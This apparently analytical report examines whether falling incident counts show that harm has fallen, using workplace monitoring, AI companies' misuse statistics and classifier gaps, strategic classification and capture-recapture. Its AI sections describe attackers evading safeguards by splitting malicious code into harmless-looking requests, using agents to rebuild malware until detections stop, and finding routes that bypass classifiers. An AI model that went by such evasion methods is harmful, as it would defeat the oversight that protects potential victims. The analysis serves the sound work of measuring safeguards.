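A significant fraction of employees cheated more when monitoring seemed to drop, which is consistent with weighing the gain against the risk. Many others did not change their behavior. According to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab, the employees who cheated more tended to see their employer as unfair or uncaring. The split resembles criminology's distinction between casual and committed offenders, but here it depends partly on how people feel about their employer.

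The results seem to contradict those of Thiel and colleagues, but the two studies made different comparisons. Nagin and colleagues varied how often calls appeared to be checked among people who already knew that the company checked them. Thiel and colleagues compared people who expected surveillance with people who did not. Introducing surveillance could weaken workers' sense of responsibility, and more frequent checks could still deter misconduct afterwards. Both studies suggest that monitoring works better where people think their employer is fair.

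Theft monitoring in restaurants is an example of substitution that does good. In *Cleaning House*, Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 restaurants whose owners introduced software that checks sales records for signs of theft. They estimated its effect from differences in when restaurants adopted it. Theft fell and productivity improved, mostly because existing staff changed their behaviour rather than because new people replaced them.

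The improvement in productivity suggests that waiters who found stealing harder put more effort into selling food and drink, which also brought them larger tips. A switch to methods of theft that the software missed could explain the fall in recorded theft, but not the improvement in productivity. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by making a competing activity less attractive. Here, the software made theft less attractive, and the restaurants gained from the extra effort waiters put into sales.

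A truck driver who can no longer work long hours can recover the lost income by covering more miles in the time he has, but the quickest way to do that is to drive dangerously fast. An employer planning to introduce monitoring could therefore start by asking how workers will try to make up for what they lose.

### Simulated computer activity

What counts as harm is harder to determine in office monitoring. In 2024, the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees in its wealth and investment business over allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to appear to be working. Simulating activity is clearly an attempt to deceive a monitor, but it is less clear how much harm it does.

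Suppose software marks two employees as idle. One has gone to the beach, and the other is reading a long contract on paper. If the employee at the beach simulates activity, he disguises a harm that already existed, which is the work he isn't doing. The employee with the contract is doing her job, so if she simulates activity, she removes a false alarm, much as the educator who writes "seggs" keeps a harmless video from being taken down. Neither the software nor a count of employees who simulate activity distinguishes these two cases.

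The deception is arguably harmful in itself. The employer has paid for time based on a false record, and a firm that manages other people's money has good reason to worry about staff who falsify records. This is a strong reason to discipline someone, but weaker evidence of how much work was lost. To measure that, the employer would have to look at what the employee produced.

A false record is also more serious when what it misstates is closely tied to the real risk. A fake driving log hides hours at the wheel, which contribute directly to fatigue. Keystrokes are much more loosely related to useful work, especially in jobs that involve reading, thinking or talking to clients. In such jobs, widespread faking of keystrokes may be as much a sign of a bad measure as of bad staff.

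Genuine activity can do more damage than simulated activity. An analyst might do five hours of useful typing and two hours of useful reading a day, under a monitor that requires six active hours. She could simulate the missing hour and still get all her work done, or she could give up an hour of reading to write emails that nobody needs. Only the simulated hour would be grounds for dismissal, but her employer would lose an hour of useful work every day if she wrote the emails.

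## What AI companies' misuse figures count

An AI company can observe much more than an employer who counts keystrokes. Every request to its chatbot passes through its systems, so it can examine what a fraudster asked for and how the model replied. But companies publish only a few totals, and the most prominent, the number of banned accounts, may be as loosely related to harm as keystrokes are to useful work.

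### From a flagged request to a published figure

Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, keeps on its policy page a 2024 plan for preventing weapons-related misuse that sets out the usual steps. A classifier scores the user's request and the model's answer in real time, and can block the answer. In slower checks afterwards, a simpler model scans the conversation, a more advanced one examines anything suspicious, and people review cases that need judgement. If the company decides someone has broken its rules, it can issue a warning, suspend the account or ban it.

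Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot for fraud in one month. The classifier flags 500 of them, reviewers confirm 300, and the company bans 200 and warns the other 100. It publishes the number of bans, 200. The next month, the amount of fraud and the chance of detection stay the same, but the company bans everyone reviewers confirm. The published figure rises to 300.

A ban total also counts accounts rather than harmful acts. Someone banned after writing 5,000 fraudulent messages from one account adds one to the total, as does someone banned after a single message. A blocked request adds nothing unless the company bans the account.

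Some misuse is hard to recognise. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Russian-speaking malware developers who used ChatGPT. It refused their openly malicious requests but helped with pieces of code that could have legitimate uses, which the developers probably combined elsewhere. OpenAI places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests like these, which also includes translating text and building websites. A classifier that judges one request at a time has little evidence that such requests are malicious.

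Detecting this kind of misuse often requires comparing requests over time. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had given less priority to later checks for biological and chemical weapons misuse because it had not found them useful enough. By August, however, it was moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who had arranged for it to keep none, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It wants the data to help find hacking campaigns whose individual requests look harmless. It has also seen attackers use a customer's compromised account against that customer, and caught several of them only by looking across many requests. Keeping data longer should raise the detection probability (d), so recorded misuse may rise even if actual misuse does not.

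### Anthropic's banned accounts

Anthropic publishes its ban totals every six months. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate |
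|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The number of bans fell by more than a third in early 2025 and then grew more than sixteenfold within a year, but several things besides the amount of misuse can change that number.

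Some of the banned users may have done nothing harmful with Claude. For the first two periods, the only grounds for a ban that Anthropic listed were violations of its Usage Policy, which sets out forbidden uses. For the last two, it also listed violations of its consumer and commercial terms and its policy on supported regions. Someone banned only for signing up from a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude could therefore be counted in the same total as someone banned for using it in ransomware attacks. The longer list may describe bans that Anthropic was already making, but if it reflects a change in enforcement, the later totals are not comparable with the earlier ones. Anthropic does not break the totals down by reason, so we cannot tell how many bans involved harmful use.

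The number of people using Claude has probably grown a lot too. Anthropic does not publish the total number of accounts alongside its ban figures, so outsiders cannot calculate what share it closes.

Repeat sign-ups also inflate the total, because someone who opens a new account after each ban can be banned many times. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes one returning group, a probably Russian influence operation that it calls "Stop News".

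Suppose that, between the last two periods, the share of users breaking the rules stayed the same, but the number of users tripled, the chance of catching a rule-breaker doubled, and each banned person used 30% more accounts. Bans would rise by a factor of 3 × 2 × 1.3, or 7.8, which is almost exactly the increase Anthropic reported. These numbers are invented, and others could produce the same increase in bans even if misuse per user had risen or fallen.

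There were about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans in both of the last two periods, which is weak evidence that the extra bans weren't mostly of accounts that spammers create in bulk. Spammers can open a new account more easily than they can appeal a ban, so we might expect banning more of them to lower the appeal rate. The success rate of appeals also rose from 3% to 11%, which suggests that Anthropic was banning more people by mistake, though its reviewers may have become more lenient. Successful appeals still amount to only 0.4% of bans, but the true share of mistaken bans is probably higher because many people who are wrongly banned don't appeal.

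Anthropic's figures on child sexual abuse material are more informative because the latest ones show how the company found it. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports. It relied on hash matching, which compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known material, and later added classifiers that can recognise new images. In the first half of 2026, it submitted 15,079 reports, of which 12,614 came from hash matches and 2,018 from the classifier for new material. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or similar dangers, and Anthropic does not explain the remaining 254.

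The new classifier cannot explain most of this increase, because hash matches alone were about 20 times the total a year earlier. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic used to count pieces of content and now counts reports. More people may have uploaded files, or the database of known material may have grown. But the breakdown lets us separate the classifier's effect from everything else, which we cannot do with the ban totals.

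### Rates per conversation

Dividing the number of harmful conversations by the number of all conversations adjusts for growth in the service, but this rate can fall while harm rises. If harmful conversations increase from 1,000 to 2,000 while all conversations increase from one million to four million, the rate falls from 0.1% to 0.05%. The rate is useful for judging how risky a typical conversation is, but the total matters more to the people harmed, such as fraud victims.

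A company can estimate such rates from a sample. Anthropic describes a research tool, Anthropic Insights, in which Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of questions about each one, such as what task the user is working on. The tool then tallies some of the answers and groups others by similarity. This method could estimate how common an ordinary kind of misuse is, if Claude recognises it.

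Sampling works much less well for rare and serious misuse. If one conversation in a million involves a real attempt to make a weapon, a random sample of 100,000 will contain no such conversation about 90% of the time, so a count of zero would not show that the service had none.

Some published percentages measure how often a safeguard intervenes, not how often people misuse the service. In June 2026, Anthropic announced a safeguard that makes its Fable 5 model less effective for people who use it to develop competing AI models. Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The traffic figure would include any harmless work the safeguard disrupted and leave out any forbidden work it missed. It also concerns a breach of Anthropic's terms that may not harm anyone outside the company.

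Unlike Roblox's hash marks, the Fable 5 safeguard is invisible to users. Someone who gets worse answers may not realise there is a safeguard to evade, which could slow adaptation. But a legitimate user who gets worse answers because the safeguard was applied by mistake has no obvious reason to appeal, so the company may find fewer of its errors.

OpenAI estimates in its October 2025 report that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it to carry them out. The true ratio may be lower, because someone who asks whether a message is a scam is easier to count than a scammer who asks for a translation. The comparison also treats each use equally, although one scammer can have hundreds of victims.

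### Counts of networks and selected cases

AI companies also publish threat reports, which describe operations their investigators have found and shut down. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month. During part of that time, Anthropic was banning more than 100,000 accounts a month. OpenAI's figure includes only networks it investigated and chose to report, while Anthropic's includes all accounts banned for any reason, so the difference does not mean that Claude attracts more misuse.

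Even OpenAI's cases differ greatly in scale. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a covert influence campaign that OpenAI linked to a single ChatGPT account, and a romance scam that used a cluster of accounts and automated access to OpenAI's models. The scammers' own messages suggested they might be dealing with hundreds of targets at once and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify this, and closing the accounts did not show whether the scam had stopped.

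In another operation, which OpenAI linked to a Russian network called Rybar, a single prompt produced seven tweets. OpenAI found six of them on X. The most viewed had more than 150,000 views and the least viewed had 57, probably because the first was posted by an account with over 600,000 followers and the second by an account with 827. A count of harmful outputs would give each tweet the same weight, regardless of its views.

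Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. It cautions that these are the most notable and novel activity the company has identified, rather than typical misuse. The cases are good evidence of what some attackers can do, but their number is a poor measure of trends because it also depends on how many investigators the company has and what it considers worth publishing.

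All the misuse in that report involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, apart from one case of illicit distillation (using a model's answers to train another model). Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against it. The safeguards may have deterred attackers or led them to use other models. But Mythos 5 was available only by invitation, Fable was new, and attackers may not have needed a better model. The reported cases are not enough to tell which of these explanations are right.

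An account also does not reliably identify the person using it. In one of Anthropic's cases, data thieves stole an organisation's credentials for an AI service and used them for about three weeks to attack others. Until someone noticed the theft, the service's records would have listed this activity under a legitimate customer.

In another case, a group whose methods resembled Russian state espionage used AI agents to check whether antivirus software and other security products were detecting its malware. If they were, the agents rebuilt the malware until the detections stopped. A new detection used to slow attackers down, but Anthropic warns that capable groups can now, at least in theory, adapt faster than defenders can respond. The case shows that AI can automate much of the cycle seen in algospeak, but not how often such attackers succeed.

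OpenAI describes a simpler disguise in its October 2025 report. A scam network either asked ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its text or seems to have removed them by hand, apparently because people had begun to treat them as a sign of AI writing. Removing the dashes might make the scammers' messages look less suspicious to victims, but it would not hide the scammers from OpenAI, which could still read their requests.

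### Misuse across several services

An AI company can usually observe only the part of an operation that uses its own models. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a growing number of the groups it disrupted appeared to be using several models. The "Stop News" operation used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed to be for other models. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware, and asked it about automating more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could not confirm whether they did.

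Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* reports that, in the cases OpenAI found, the groups typically planned with ChatGPT and used other models to carry out their plans. Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence team, told reporters that investigators so get "just a glimpse" of how these groups use a particular model. OpenAI might record the planning of an operation without learning what the operation did, while another company might see only the later steps and miss their purpose.

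Using several models is not necessarily relocation. Someone who writes a prompt in ChatGPT and makes a video elsewhere may just want a better video tool. The closest thing to relocation in the October report involves an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025. OpenAI linked it to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. The actor may have moved to Claude after a ban, but could also have been using both services from the start. Without Anthropic's report, OpenAI might not have known about the connection.

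OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a clearer case of harm continuing after a refusal. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI then found matching hashtags and memes online. A company that counts refusals as prevented harm would include this one, although the campaign apparently went ahead.

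We do not know whether another model helped. The user already had a detailed draft, and the wider programme described in the user's reports employed hundreds of people, so they could have finished the plan without one. The refusal may also have delayed or weakened the campaign, since the later report covered only five of the draft's six themes. The campaign had little visible effect. The most popular meme OpenAI found on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, had 108 views, and the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

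OpenAI discovered the connection only because the user came back. Someone who gives up after a refusal and someone who takes the whole task to another company look the same in OpenAI's logs, because neither makes another request. Published cases will tend to miss both and include people who return or leave traces elsewhere. The user's reports also mentioned locally run DeepSeek and Qwen models, and the developers of open-weight models cannot see local use.

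These cases show that misuse crosses services, but not how much of it moved because of a safeguard. To estimate that, researchers would need to know which services a group used before a refusal or ban and how its activity changed on all of them. They would also need to know what similar groups did over the same period without such a restriction, because the group might have changed tools for other reasons, such as price or quality.

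### Eleven months without biological-weapons filters

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's second public assessment of the dangers from its models, disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers or talked to it to help improve it. The gap lasted from May 2025 until April 2026 and offers a rare look at what happened in a channel without monitoring. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges, an average of some 2,700 each. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises the disclosure.

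This happened because a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking of harmful answers and the logging of flags. Coverage (s) on these platforms was therefore zero, so the number of recorded incidents (R) was also zero, regardless of what the contractors were doing.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check the messages people had sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers so the company can fix the weakness. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had either harmless or harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

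This is reassuring, but not conclusive. Sonnet 5 may have missed some harmful conversations, and red-teaming would be a good cover for someone who really wanted dangerous information. If ten of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that, before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with a company that employed its contractors, for example as a red-teamer.

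Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It expects that someone without expertise would need weeks or months of help to make a biological weapon. Very few people want to make one, so removing a filter may not lead to much misuse even among 50,000 people. The contractors may also have assumed that someone was checking their work, which could have deterred them even without any real chance of detection, as with the students who believed in Proctorio.

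This result may not apply to the public or to other kinds of misuse. The contractors were doing paid work for vendors that had vetted them, though often not very thoroughly. People looking for help with a weapon might be more likely to use an unfiltered public service, especially if others had told them about it. Fraud is also much more common than biological terrorism, so harm could accumulate much faster from a similar gap in fraud detection.

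Some misuse did occur on the contractor platforms. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which also lacked biological-weapons filters. Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the company reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. Mowshowitz was more concerned that the contractors might have used the access for distillation, which a search for biological misuse would have missed.

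The gap also undermined Anthropic's earlier assessment of its classifier coverage. Its February 2026 report listed the users who could work without the classifiers, including up to 10,000 at a life sciences company, people with US security clearances on a government service, and a few hundred others. The list did not include the contractor platforms, which about 50,000 people had used without the same protection. Anthropic rated the risk from biological and chemical weapons misuse as very low in that report, but has since raised its rating for that period to low. It now thinks other similar gaps are more likely than it had assumed.

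Mowshowitz suggests that someone who claims to have got past Anthropic's classifiers may well have found a route that bypassed them, rather than a way to fool them. Testing how well a classifier resists disguised requests would not reveal such a route. To find one, a company would have to check whether every route to its models passes through the classifier, for instance by sending known test requests through each route and checking that each request is flagged in the logs.

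## When a falling incident rate shows that harm has fallen

An operator that introduces a safeguard and then records fewer incidents will naturally conclude that the safeguard reduced harm. That may well be true, but it follows only if four premises hold:

1. Detection did not worsen. The monitor still records as large a share of the harmful acts in the channels it watches.
2. Coverage did not shrink. As large a share of the harm still takes place in those channels.
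3. The denominator is comparable. If the figure is a rate, it divides incidents by the same kind of activity as before.
4. Harm would not have fallen anyway.

The first three connect the incident rate to harm. The fourth is needed to connect the fall in harm to the safeguard, because an operator could see a real fall in harm and wrongly credit the safeguard for it.

### The break-even point

We can write R = H × s × d once for the period before the safeguard (0) and once for the period after it (1). Dividing one by the other and rearranging gives

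H₁/H₀ = (R₁/R₀) × (s₀/s₁) × (d₀/d₁)

In the 1,000-act example, recorded incidents fell to 45% of their earlier level, coverage fell from 1 to 0.78, and average detection fell from 0.6 to 0.39. The ratio of harm after to harm before is therefore

0.45 × 1.286 × 1.556 = 0.90

Harm stays the same when s × d falls in the same proportion as R. If R falls to 45% of its earlier value, harm is unchanged when s × d also falls to 45%. In the example, s × d halved from 0.60 to 0.30, so harm fell slightly. At 0.27, it would not have fallen at all. Moderate declines in both factors can be enough to cause this, because if coverage and detection each fall by a third, their product falls to 44% of its earlier value.

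A 5% fall in recorded incidents is therefore weak evidence that harm has fallen, since the same fall would appear if harm stayed constant and the classifier caught 57% of acts instead of 60%. A 95% fall is stronger evidence, but it can also mislead. Local traffic to the pornography sites that restricted access would have seemed almost to vanish, although browsing panels suggest that about four-fifths of the viewing continued. If coverage falls to zero, as it did for Anthropic's unlogged contractor traffic, nobody can estimate harm from the log, because the formula divides by zero.

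### Detection once people respond

A safeguard gives people a reason to disguise what they do, so detection may fall just when the operator starts to rely on it. The first premise may still hold, because operators improve their monitors too. If retraining had raised the detection rate d from 0.6 to 0.8 and nobody had moved elsewhere, a fall in recorded incidents to 45% of their earlier level would mean that harm had fallen to 34% of its earlier level. But developers usually measure such improvements on data from before people responded to the safeguard.

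Strategic classification is the formal study of people who respond to a classifier. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f that accepts people (+1) or rejects them (−1). Contestant, whose features are x, can change them to y at a cost c(x, y), and picks the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

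Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 to Contestant, who therefore changes features only if the cost is below 2. Jury wants to classify people correctly according to their original features.

Their example is a school that uses the number of books in a child's home to predict success. Suppose the school wants to admit children from homes with at least 100 books, each extra book costs a family 0.04, and a family will buy books to get its child in only if they cost less than 2 in total. If the school publishes a threshold of 100, a family with 51 books will buy another 49 for 1.96. Every family with 51 to 99 books gets in this way, and nobody reads more. The school can correct for this by raising the threshold to 149. A family with 100 books will still buy the 49 it needs, but a family with 99 won't buy 50, because they would cost 2.

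The higher threshold sorts families perfectly, but a family that already had 100 books now has to buy 49 that it doesn't want. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls such costs the social burden. Developers impose the same burden when they broaden a content filter to catch disguised posts, because the health educator who writes "seggs" then has to find an even more obscure word.

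Keeping the classifier secret gives limited protection against adaptation. Hardt and colleagues note that its details can leak, and that outsiders can often work them out from its decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) adds that people will try to adapt even when they don't know the rule.

A better defence is to rely on features that are hard or self-defeating to change. Hardt and colleagues tested this on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer who removes the link to his malware gets past a filter that looks for the link, but his message no longer serves its purpose. A classifier that took these obstacles into account did better than a standard one even when there was only a little gaming. Hardt and colleagues modelled the spammers' responses rather than observing them, so the result supports the principle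 but doesn't measure how well it works in practice.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as a special case of performative prediction, in which the data depend on the model in use.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe one of the broader theory's main results, which concerns a developer who repeatedly fits a new model to the data that the last one produced. Let ε be how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β how strongly the training objective responds to a change in the data, and γ how sharply that objective curves around its best value. If the objective is smooth and strongly convex and εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges on a stable model. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. At 0.5, a distance of 8 shrinks to at most 4, then 2, then 1. At 1 or above, the theorem does not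 guarantee convergence, and the developer may have to keep retraining as behaviour changes, as with algospeak.

If the incident count levels off after several rounds of retraining, this may only mean that the monitor and its users have stopped adjusting to each other. Harm could have settled at a high or low level.

### Planted cases and unflagged samples

The most direct way to measure d is to plant cases. Testers carry out acts that they know should count as violations, or safe imitations of them, and count how many the monitor records. For example, Bergmans and colleagues paid students to cheat. An operator comparing two periods has to plant cases in both.

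It also needs many planted cases. Suppose testers plant 100 cases before the safeguard and 100 after it, and the monitor catches 60 of the first set and 39 of the second. The ratio d₀/d₁ is about 1.54, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 2.06. Even if we know the other quantities in the 1,000-act example exactly, harm after the safeguard could be between 66% and 119% of its earlier level. With 1,000 planted cases in each period, the range narrows to about 82% to 99%, which is just enough to tell that harm fell.

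The test cases must also resemble what people currently do. If testers reuse last year's wording, the monitor may catch every test case while real users evade it with new code words. People also have to agree on what counts as a violation. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (2025) notes that user posts have no ground-truth labels, so a filter's accuracy is not well defined.

A second method is to examine a random sample of what the monitor did not flag. *MCPHunt* (2026) did this with AI agents rather than people. Its detector looks for exact copies of secret values in what an agent sends out, and it had passed as clean 698 records in which the agent had read sensitive data. The researchers picked 150 of these at random and had a language model look for partial copies and descriptions as well. The model marked 12 (8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6 to 13.5%), which scales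 to about 56 of the 698, with a plausible range of 32 to 94.

The language model's second look can also be wrong. If it wrongly marked 2% of clean records, about three of the 12 records it marked would be mistakes. People should therefore check the records it marks and some of those it passes.

When a harm is rare, a simple random sample will contain almost no cases of it. An operator can sample more heavily where misses seem likely, such as among messages that scored just below the threshold, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It should still sample some low-scoring messages, because well-disguised harmful messages get low scores.

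### Harm outside the monitor's view

Planting test cases and reviewing samples of unflagged activity measure detection only in the channels the monitor watches. If fraudsters move to a rival service, both tests could show excellent results while the harm continues there.

The operator can reasonably reply that moving takes effort, and that many people did not follow in the Reddit and Kiwi Farms cases. It can also make the narrower claim that harm on its own service fell. Coverage is then 1 by definition, and the second premise is no longer needed. This is a fair standard for a company that controls only its own service, but a government that wants fewer fraud victims needs to know the total harm.

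A victim survey can estimate the total even when researchers don't know where the harm happened. They ask a random sample of people whether anyone has defrauded, threatened or harassed them, on any platform. Such surveys work badly for people who don't know that they are victims, such as a woman who has never seen the fake images of her, and for harms like exam cheating that have no obvious victim to ask. The sample also needs to be large. If 2% of people are victims in a year, a sample of 5,000 will include about 100 victims, with a margin of error of roughly 20%, which is too wide to reliably detect the 10% fall in the 1,000-act example.

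Capture-recapture is another way to estimate what nobody recorded. Ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use two lists of cases in place of the two catches. If the first list has n₁ cases, the second has n₂, and m cases appear on both, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

The reasoning is that if the first list contains 30% of the cases on the second, it probably contains about 30% of all cases.

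In the 1,000-act example, the monitor recorded 270 acts in the period after people adapted. Suppose a helpline for victims, which takes reports about any platform, recorded 200 acts in the same period, and 60 acts are on both lists. The estimate is 270 × 200 / 60 = 900, which is the true number. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a version adjusted for small samples, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which here gives 892, with a 95% confidence interval of about 730 to 1,055. The interval includes the original 1,000, so the estimate cannot show that harm fell, even with this fairly good overlap.

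The estimate included the 200 relocated acts, which the monitor could not see, because the helpline was as likely to hear about them as about any others. If the helpline took reports only about the monitored platform, it would have about 156 reports, with 60 still on both lists. The estimate would then be 700, the number of acts on that platform. The second list therefore has to cover the places where harm may have moved.

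The Dutch paper lists four assumptions: a clearly defined population, reliable matching between the lists, independent lists, and an equal chance for every case of appearing on each list. Independence is the hardest to defend here. Suppose victims report 30% of plain abuse on the monitored platform but only 10% of disguised abuse, because they are less sure what it means. The monitor also catches a smaller share of disguised abuse. There would be 150 reports, 75 of them also on the monitor's list, and the estimate would be 540 when the true number was 700. Before people adapted, there was no disguise and so no such bias. The disguise that the method was supposed to reveal would therefore make harm appear to fall further than it had.

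The estimate can also be too high. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* explains that this happens when a case on one list is less likely to be on the other. A filter that blocks messages would have this effect, because the intended victim never sees a blocked message and cannot report it. The filter's list and the list of victims' reports would hardly overlap, so the estimate would be far too high.

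Two lists alone are not enough to test whether they are independent, as *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* points out. A third list makes it possible to model some of the dependence, but the estimate may then depend on which model is used. In *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, Silverman (2019) revisits his own estimate, published by the British government, that the country had 10,000 to 13,000 victims of modern slavery. He had used six overlapping lists, and a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers, depending on how they treated the connections between lists.

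*On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) suggests testing capture-recapture methods on subsets of the data for which the true total is known. An operator could do something similar by planting a known number of cases and checking whether the method recovers that number. For now, capture-recapture seems better suited to showing that a lot of harm is missing from the records than to detecting a modest change in the amount of harm.

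### Harmless use and the denominator

Companies often report incidents per million messages or per thousand users. If N is the amount of activity and r = R/N is the rate, the formula needs one more factor:

H₁/H₀ = (r₁/r₀) × (N₁/N₀) × (s₀/s₁) × (d₀/d₁)

Growth in harmless use lowers the incident rate without lowering harm, for example when a chat service adds a popular homework helper. If the rate in the 1,000-act example had fallen to 45% of its earlier level while use doubled, recorded incidents would have fallen only to 90% of their earlier number. With the same losses of coverage and detection, harm would have risen by 80%.

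An incident rate can still be a fairer measure of a safeguard than the total number of incidents. If a service doubles in size and its new users are as likely to cause harm as the old ones, the total will rise even if the safeguard works as well as ever. The objection to using a rate applies when the mix of use has changed, which can't be detected from the total alone either.

Publishing both the number of incidents and the amount of activity would solve part of the problem. A company could also calculate the rate for one unchanging type of use, or for accounts that existed throughout both periods. But that group of accounts excludes any that the company banned in the first period, so its rate will fall even if every banned person has opened a new account.

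### Changes that would have happened anyway

Operators tend to introduce safeguards when harm is unusually high, and such periods tend to end, so the safeguard may have caused little of even a correctly measured fall. The operator's best counterargument is the timing of the fall, since a seasonal trend is unlikely to halve harm on the day a filter goes live. But people can start to disguise or relocate their acts on the same day, so an abrupt fall in recorded incidents supports only the fourth premise, not the first two.

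A stronger test is to introduce the safeguard at different times for randomly chosen groups. The groups still waiting for it show what would have happened without it. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 users in each. In 2022 the company introduced a comment filter in five waves. The filter acted only after someone had reported a comment, by which time many people had read it, and views of offensive comments fell by just 12%. In the second trial, which began in November 2023, software scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them and hid the offensive ones from half the participants. In that half, views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

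If harm means exposure to offensive posts, it fell almost as much as the 95% figure suggests. But the filter did not significantly change how much offensive content people wrote in either trial, so Nextdoor would have been wrong to take the figure as a sign that its users had become kinder.

The trials provide less evidence about disguise. The filter changed what the participants saw, but people in the comparison group could still read the participants' own offensive posts. Authors might react differently if their posts reached fewer people, particularly if they noticed. The trials also did not follow anyone to other platforms.

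Staggered introduction can also mislead if harm moves into the comparison group. Suppose two regions have 1,000 harmful acts each, and a safeguard in the first pushes 200 of them into the second without stopping any. The first region now has 800 and the second 1,200. The safeguard appears to have cut harm by a third, although the total is still 2,000. Researchers therefore need to watch nearby channels too, and keep some comparison groups that are too far away for the harm to move into.

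### Drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

We can check whether harm has fallen without relying on the monitor by using records of deaths, injuries or money lost. These records can be noisy, as the truck crash figures were, and the harms they cover have many causes, but they still include deaths caused by behavior that was disguised from the monitor.

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) used accident records in this way. The study covered 223 police stations in Rajasthan, India, where drink-driving checks had been extremely rare. The local police chief named the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some stations, chosen at random, always held their checkpoints at the best of the three, on the same day of the week as far as possible. Others rotated among all three on random days. A control group ran no campaign. Human officers ran the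 checks, but the question of whether people can predict them applies equally to checks run by software.

| | Fixed checkpoints | Rotating checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Drunk drivers caught per night during the campaign | Fell | Steady |
| Accidents at night | No significant change | −35% |
| Deaths at night | No significant change | −36% |
| Drunk drivers at a final check on the second-best road | −32% | −63% |

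The clear fall in accidents came from the rotating checkpoints, where the number of drivers caught held steady, rather than the fixed ones, where it fell. A police chief who looked only at the number caught would have drawn the wrong conclusion, because a falling count looks like deterrence and a steady one looks like failure.

Across all stations with checkpoints, accidents at night fell by 17% and deaths by 25%. The paper's abstract attributes these figures to rotating checkpoints alone, but its results section reports them for fixed and rotating checkpoints combined. The difference between the two kinds was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. The 36% fall in deaths was only marginally significant.

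Banerjee and colleagues think drivers learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints. Police caught fewer drunk drivers per night at these sites the more often they checked them, but frequency made no such difference at rotating sites. The final check, held on the second-best road at every participating station, complicates this explanation. Where all the earlier checks had been on the best road, police still caught about a third fewer drunk drivers than in the control group, so drivers had not simply switched to the next most obvious route. They may have used smaller roads, or drunk less for a while without reducing accidents enough for the study to detect. Only 109 stations carried out the final check, and the effect at the fixed stations lasted about 39 days.

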